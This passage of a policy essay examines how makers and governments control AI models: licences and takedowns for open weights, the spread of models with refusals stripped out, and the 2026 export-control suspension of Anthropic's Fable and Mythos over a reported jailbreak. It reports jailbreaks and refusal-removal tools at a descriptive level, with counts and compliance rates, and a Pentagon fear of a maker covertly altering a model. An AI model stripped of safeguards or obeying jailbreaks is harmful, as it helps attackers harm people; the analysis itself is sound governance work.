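months to train the model, which is about 27 months with $10 million and 53 months with $1 million. In practice, hardly anyone will wait that long. If a company with $50 million trains the model after eight months and publishes the weights, a criminal with no training budget can download it on the same day. The spread of an ability therefore depends much more on the first capable developer willing to publish than on what the average criminal can afford. This is why the gaps that AISI measured are a matter of months, although few organisations could pay to train such a model.

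The leader's continued progress helps the hospital only if someone uses it for defence. A newer model can probably find and suggest repairs for the flaws that an older one would exploit, but the hospital still has to install them.

### What a delay is worth

Restricting a hosted model buys defenders time before others can use the same ability without its safeguards. Suppose a new hosted model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and that each month hospitals repair a fixed share r of the systems that still have it. After D months, the share still vulnerable is

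(1 − r)^D

The table uses the two ends of AISI's range for D.

| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

If hospitals repair 10% a month, three more months of restriction reduce the share still vulnerable from 66% to 48%. Repairing 30% a month would reduce it to 24% without any extra delay. If hospitals repair nothing, the delay postpones the attacks but leaves every hospital as vulnerable as before.

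Anthropic tried to use such a delay by restricting Mythos and launching Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, says that the company delayed general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Securing software is a sensible use of the time, but it helps only users who install the repairs to the software that those organisations check. The British hospitals that could not use Mythos 5.1 had to rely on other people's work.

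The head start may also be shorter than it seems. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could. They cited work by the security company AISLE on several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. For those flaws, restricting Mythos would have given defenders little extra time, although a model that finds them with less help could still let more people carry out attacks.

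Seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to develop and test a vaccine and give it to everyone who needs it. AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities. If the gap in biology were similar, a company that withheld a dangerous biological ability would mostly postpone the risk, unless governments had begun preparing long before.

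## Licences, takedowns and other powers of makers over published weights

A developer that publishes weights keeps some influence over the copies, though it cannot recall them. It can attach conditions to their use, delete the page they came from, press the companies that store or run them, and decide what to publish next.

### Conditions that travel with the weights

The MIT licence, which developers of ordinary software have used for decades, sets no limits on use. Anyone may copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. DeepSeek and Z.AI have both released models under it. Someone who writes ransomware with one of these models may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the licence.

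Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, add a list of banned uses. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, bans breaking the law, exploiting children and spreading falsehoods to harm people, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include the same bans in their agreement with the next user. In principle, the bans therefore apply to every later user through a chain of contracts.

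The licence also bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so a clinic that adapted the model to read X-rays would be in breach. Another clause reserves the maker's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the maker usually cannot do so once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates a separate acceptable use policy and requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates their licence. Meta can also exclude whole regions. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant people or companies based in the European Union the rights to any Llama 4 model that handles more than text, although they may use products that others have built with one.

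### What enforcement requires

To enforce a licence, a maker has to discover the breach, find the person responsible and convince a court that it has a right to object. The first two are hard because the maker has no usage records. Meta requires people to accept its terms before they download Llama, but according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with such a requirement account for only a few per cent of downloads. People who re-upload a model often remove the requirement.

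Makers may struggle to enforce licences over published weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States, because copyright needs a human author and weights are the output of an automatic calculation. An open licence gives permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, so without copyright nobody needs the permission. The maker could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a stranger may have agreed to nothing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.

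This is a forecast of what courts would do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes copyright in weights as unlikely, but notes the lack of settled precedent. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, makers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court over its terms, even though many people were openly using image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that made such pictures with open models, but the suit relied on California's business law, not on any maker's licence.

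Henderson and Lemley do not regret that the terms look weak, because they think private bans discourage honest research and competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful, though they accept that this leaves makers with even fewer tools against misuse.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to each maker's discretion and describes the restrictions as a deterrent even when nobody enforces them. They could plausibly deter a company with lawyers and assets, much as the law against DVD-copying software worked best against shops.

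### Terms that get lost

Licence terms deter only people who know about them, and software projects often drop the terms when they reuse a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, into about 136,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, checking the code to confirm that each project loaded the model. Where the model had a licence written specially for AI, only 0.4% of the projects kept those terms. Across all licences, 35.5% of the pairings of a model with a project broke the model's licence by the researchers' rules, mostly because the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

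These figures don't show that anyone used a model for a banned purpose. When a project fetches a model from its original page, anyone can still find the original licence there. The result also depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. Under a European Union table that lacks AI-specific terms, only 3.2% of the same links had conflicts. Even so, the chain of contracts that RAIL licences rely on seems to break almost every time someone builds software on a model.

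Developers also neglect easier duties. MIT and similar licences require little more than including the licence text, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the models labelled with such licences did not include it.

### Llama and China's military

In June 2024 a group of Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, described a chatbot called ChatBIT that they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama model. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* lists intelligence analysis and command decision-making among the chatbot's intended uses. Meta's policy forbids military use and espionage.

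Reuters reported the case that November, and Meta replied that any use by the army was unauthorised. Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public (Reuters, in Daily Maverick, 2024). The use was discovered because the researchers had published a paper about their work, and an army that published nothing might never have been caught.

Meta said the role of a single outdated model was irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Meta may be right that the model did little harm, but that would mean the ban on military use was not preventing much harm. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for military work. A large contractor would presumably value that permission, because it would not want to build a product that openly breached a supplier's terms.

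### Withdrawing a model

Makers have also tried to remove leaked weights from the internet. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed some material. Websites often comply with such notices without waiting for a court to decide whether the copyright exists. But the weights were also spreading directly between users' computers, where there was no website to notify, and they remained easy to find. That July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use.

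In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already copied the weights put them back on Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little basis for objecting.

In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image generators, without giving a reason. Software that fetched the model from that page stopped working until its developers switched to one of the many copies, but people who had already saved the file were unaffected.

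US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight Gemma model had fabricated a criminal allegation against her, with links to news stories that did not exist. Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Developers could still send requests to Gemma on Google's servers or download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

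If Google mainly wanted to stop casual visitors from using Gemma to look up facts, this probably worked, because few of them would install a model to ask it about a senator. Google has complete control over its own servers. In a later thread on its developer forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, users reported that the hosted version of Gemma 3 had stopped responding while Gemma 4 still worked. Anyone who had downloaded Gemma 3 could still use it.

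### Sites, clouds and payment companies

A model-sharing site can remove other people's copies as well as the original, so it has more power than the maker. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined how people on Hugging Face share models that have had their refusals removed. Some accounts remove the refusals, and others compress the modified models so that they run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies.

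That concentration makes the three accounts an obvious target. One of them, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but does not count them. More than a thousand accounts do this work, and much of it is automated, so others could probably replace the largest ones fairly quickly.

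Making stripped models less convenient might achieve more than trying to eliminate them. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended one. An AI model classified a quarter of these projects as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the supply of stripped models surged, and it coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with one command. If that service refused to list stripped models, the copies would still exist, but fewer casual users might use them.

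Companies that run models for others mostly leave compliance to the customer. Databricks, for example, links to each maker's licence and tells customers they are responsible for following it. Yet few hosts seem to want models stripped of their safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found one stripped model among 529 on a large service that sells access to many companies' models. This restraint is voluntary, and 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own stripped model and sells access to it.

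People can also run open models without a commercial host. SentinelLABS' *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries, outside the monitoring that large platforms provide. Most of their owners may be doing nothing wrong, but no maker or cloud company can check.

Payment companies can put pressure on sites that need their services. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Its card processor left anyway. Users then re-uploaded thousands of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face.

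### How many modified models there are

Several groups have counted models stripped of their safeguards, using different methods. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure for one popular method of removing refusals. Digital Today's *GitHub tool bypasses AI safeguards* reports what one tool's developer claims about its use.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
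|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Modified models and repackaged copies on Hugging Face, to September 2025 | 8,608, with 43.1 million downloads |
| 10a Labs | Stripped models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| WYSU | Models stripped by one method, May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Digital Today | Models made with one tool, by its author's count | Over 3,500, with more than 13 million downloads |

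The totals overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have caught some models whose safeguards nobody had removed. But the 20 modified models he tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, since one person may download a model many times and others may get it from a friend. The 43.1 million downloads of stripped models are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model. Stripped models are therefore a small part of what people download, though a few capable criminals could still do a lot of damage with them.

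The trend in the number of models stripped of their safeguards is clearer than the total. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in mid-2025, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable new models to modify. Then a tool appeared that let users strip a model with a single command. 10a Labs found that the number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

### What makers keep

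A maker has most influence over a published model when few people can run it themselves. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes and need a lot of hardware, so most people will use the model through a cloud company. Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and says it will probably cover almost every cloud platform that resells models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights came out.

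Moonshot could use these agreements to require classifiers or identity checks, which would restore some of the control points of a hosted model, but there is no sign that it has. The public licence bans no particular uses and only requires users to obey the law, and Interconnected says the agreements are probably about sharing revenue. Governments could also regulate the agreements. But neither a company that runs K3 only for its own purposes nor a criminal with enough hardware needs one.

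Makers also decide how to release their later models and on what terms. Moonshot released K2 on terms close to the MIT licence and tightened them for K3, but people who have K2 can keep using it under the old terms. Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. Businesses that want the newest model, technical support or a recognised supplier have good reason to respect a maker's wishes.

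That reason is weaker for organisations that chose open weights to be independent. *Guardrails Under Test* lists privacy, control, sovereignty and cost among the attractions. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines would probably still read the licence and install a safer version if the maker published one, because it has auditors, insurers and a reputation to think about. A ransomware gang needs neither support nor the maker's approval, and last year's model may be good enough. The maker can withhold only a better model from the gang, and only by not publishing the weights.

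## Government power over hosted models

A maker that keeps its weights on its own servers can switch a model off, and a government with authority over the maker can order it to do so. The United States used this power in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models. It had previously applied such controls to the chips that train and run AI models, but never to a model.

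### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, except permanent residents. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes.

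A host usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which shows nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. An American tester at an American hospital lost access to Fable, although the order did not apply to her. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models kept working.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. RANE's *U.S.,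 Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that the White House was worried about Chinese access.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, hardly any company could release a new one.

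Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from its tests. But its argument about the general rule does not depend on them. In a report on earlier models, AISI had reported finding universal jailbreaks, which are much worse than narrow ones, in every system it had tested.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Officials who learn of one weakness three days after a release can't know how many others there are. A hosted model is also easy to switch back on. Collingridge would probably have approved of a short pause for testing.

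An order based on nationality is harder to defend. The order did not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak, yet it required a British hospital to get a licence to defend itself. Blocking only China would have fitted the reported worry better, though Chinese companies had already used resellers and false accounts to get around such blocks.

The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

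Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for testing. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic describes the centre's view correctly, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified a worldwide shutdown.

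### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, with immediate effect. The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

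The department can require a licence only for exports. Under American rules, these include sending controlled technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreign national inside the United States, known as a deemed export. Lawyers disagree about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Fable. The table shows three possible answers.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
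|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service |

Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected Fable's customers. Rozenshtein points out that it might also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the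 jailbreak.

Dangerous answers give the government a more promising basis for controlling what customers do. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build such a tool might count as technology. Most of Fable's answers contain no such information, so Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify a blanket ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

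To restrict all use, Commerce would have to argue that using a model releases the technology inside it. *Harvard Law Review* considers this a stretch, because customers send and receive text without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the department itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies can distil any model they can use.

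*Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version computers run. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and export rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison seems fair, since distillation is also laborious and copies only part of the original.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The bill suggests that existing law did not clearly cover such use, though legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with little reason to settle the question.

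### What the shutdown cost

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He complained that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others blamed Anthropic. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. He also pointed out that the controls on encryption software in the 1990s had failed.

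R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good argument against controlling published weights, but Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the shutdown took effect the same night as the order. The encryption controls failed because copies of the software had already left the country, whereas Fable's weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers.

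The order's main weakness was that it made American models look unreliable. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders that any company could run on its own hardware. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) interprets this as a response to the order. Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. The Japanese company Sakana similarly promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering leading abilities "without the risk of export controls".

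GLM-5.2 was a poor replacement for Fable. It did about as well as older Claude models in AISI's hacking tests, and customers who lost Fable could still use the newer Opus 4.8. But a foreign hospital that installed GLM-5.2 on its own machines no longer had to worry about an order from Washington. It is hard to tell how many customers switched for this reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but the Chinese models must have gained most of that share before June.

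If enough customers do switch, each order like this one will leave the US government with less power over AI. Defenders also lost access to Fable and Mythos during the suspension. Neither effect would matter much if the jailbreak had been about to give attackers a new weapon, but the government has not published evidence that it was.

### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a gentler approach. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could do the following:

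1. Ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway, because it invoked no existing law that would allow one.

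The Fable letter did invoke one, and other companies could see what might happen if they refused a request. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* had reached much the same conclusion in June 2026.

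Conner's label fits what happened to GPT-5.6, although OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. No one has identified a law that a company would break by ignoring the framework, and the export controls that make the threat credible might not survive a legal challenge. But few companies would want to lose their best product for weeks to test that in court.

In one respect the arrangement is worse for companies than a licence, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters to Britain, whose AISI did not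 get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

Conner also worries that a president could use a secret system to favour one political party or a company in which the president's family had invested. He gives no evidence that this has happened. He proposes a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

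### Recall powers in Europe and China

The European Union already has a law of roughly this kind. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk while the model stays on sale. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching more customers, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. A company that hosts its model could do both by cutting off its European users.

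If a provider doesn't comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can test the model and hold talks with the provider, which may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them when the Fable jailbreak came to light. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

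This procedure should protect companies better than a secret letter does, but it is likely to be slower. It also applies only to the European market. The US government was able to switch Fable off for everyone, including Europeans, because it has authority over the company that runs the model. The Commission could keep Fable from Europeans, but it could not make Anthropic withdraw the model from Americans, or restore it to Europeans against an American order.

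China checks models earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every public AI service there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine or suspend providers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this shows a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. That seems right, but China's reviews enforce political censorship, so the example also supports Conner's worry about abuse.

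### When the maker restricts the government

Makers sometimes try to restrict what governments do with their models. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, in March 2025. The usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

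In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

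Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The "supply chain risk" label lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

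Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally made the designation in early March. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The court found that Anthropic had no means of doing this. Once the company has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't see the requests, change the model or shut it down. It also has no technical way to enforce its usage policy, so the two prohibitions were only contract terms. In terms of control, Claude Gov is therefore closer to an open-weight model than to Fable, even though Anthropic never published its weights. Anthropic did know who its customer was, unlike Meta when Chinese military researchers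 used Llama.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The judge added that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

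A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear makes more sense for future models than for those already delivered. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before using it, but these tests might miss a carefully hidden change.

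The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter an important technology can put operations at risk even if the supplier plans no sabotage. That is true, and every customer of a hosted model faces the same risk. This risk is a good reason to have a second supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid military contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defence.

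The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

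Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal could affect only the Pentagon's use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

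## Government power over published weights

The Commerce Department's order in June cut off everyone's access to Fable in one evening because the weights were still on servers Anthropic controlled. No company can carry out such an order for weights it has published. Before publication, a government can stop the developer if it has authority over them. Afterwards, it can limit distribution by restricting the websites that store the files, the cloud companies that run them and the businesses that build products on them. It can also act against people who already have copies, once it has found them.

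| | Before publication | Distribution | Copies already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal rule requires a licence or a test | Officials have considered limits on hosts and on Chinese developers, but have not imposed them | Bills would stop federal agencies and their suppliers from using Chinese models |
| European Union | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks, whether or not they publish the weights | The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model | Someone who retrains a model heavily takes on a developer's duties |
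| China | The state can stop any Chinese developer, and proposed formal export limits in October 2026 | Public AI services must register | Regulators can't see a copy that runs offline |

### Why American export controls end at publication

American export rules generally don't cover software or technical information that its owner has made available to everyone without limits on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. A developer might need a licence to send unpublished weights to one company in Beijing, but can normally publish the same weights to the whole world without one. This exclusion makes sense for a physics paper, since there is little point in licensing what anyone can read, but it means that developers need the least permission for the kind of weight release that is hardest to undo.

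The Biden administration tried to control weights directly with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that the rule kept the exception for published weights. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so each release of a more capable open model would have narrowed the control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it.

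Removing the exception would be drastic. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would still do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints. In practice, these are mostly companies that help others get or run the weights.

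### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, China could have kept the weights private. The United States had no authority over Moonshot, so its officials discussed what they could do to Americans who used the model.

Most of the ideas were a year old. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the administration had considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025, including an official warning to American companies, but officials who wanted to avoid regulation had blocked them all. K3 revived the discussion. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, also lists sanctions and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developers.

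| Option | How it would work | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist | Americans would need a licence to supply a listed developer | People who download the weights and send nothing back |
| Liability for hosts | Hosts would have to guarantee a Chinese model's security and pay for any breach | Companies that run the model themselves |
| Ban on cloud dealings | American cloud companies could not do business with the developer | Hosts of models whose licences require no agreement with the developer |
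| Procurement rules | Federal agencies could not buy or use the model | Everyone who does no government work |

The Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, is an odd tool for restricting imported models because it controls what Americans send to a company. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes export controls on imports as a "puzzling idea". It also mentions emergency economic powers, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from them, and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

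A ban on cloud dealings would hurt Moonshot more than most Chinese developers, because the licence for its K3 model requires large hosts to sign an agreement with the company. A host can offer a DeepSeek model under the MIT licence without contacting DeepSeek.

None of these options would have done much to stop a ransomware gang with its own hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in July, writing that a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His argument is more convincing because Anthropic would have gained from a ban on cheap competitors. He did, however, ask for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

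The industry's opposition was quick and well organised. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X on 24 July. *Regulate, Don't Ban* counts 179 AI companies that signed a letter against restrictions, with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX joining later. OpenAI signed even though, according to The Decoder, it and Anthropic had been pressing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. That was true of both sides, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

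The administration backed down and turned to making American open models more competitive. In August, officials finished a voluntary testing framework, which remains unpublished. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, its text says that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. The quoted wording leaves room to test a model before its maker publishes the weights, but accounts of the framework describe open models, including American ones, as entirely outside it.

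By mid-October the government had not put any of the developers on the blacklist over distillation, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports. Congress was considering narrower limits:

- The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
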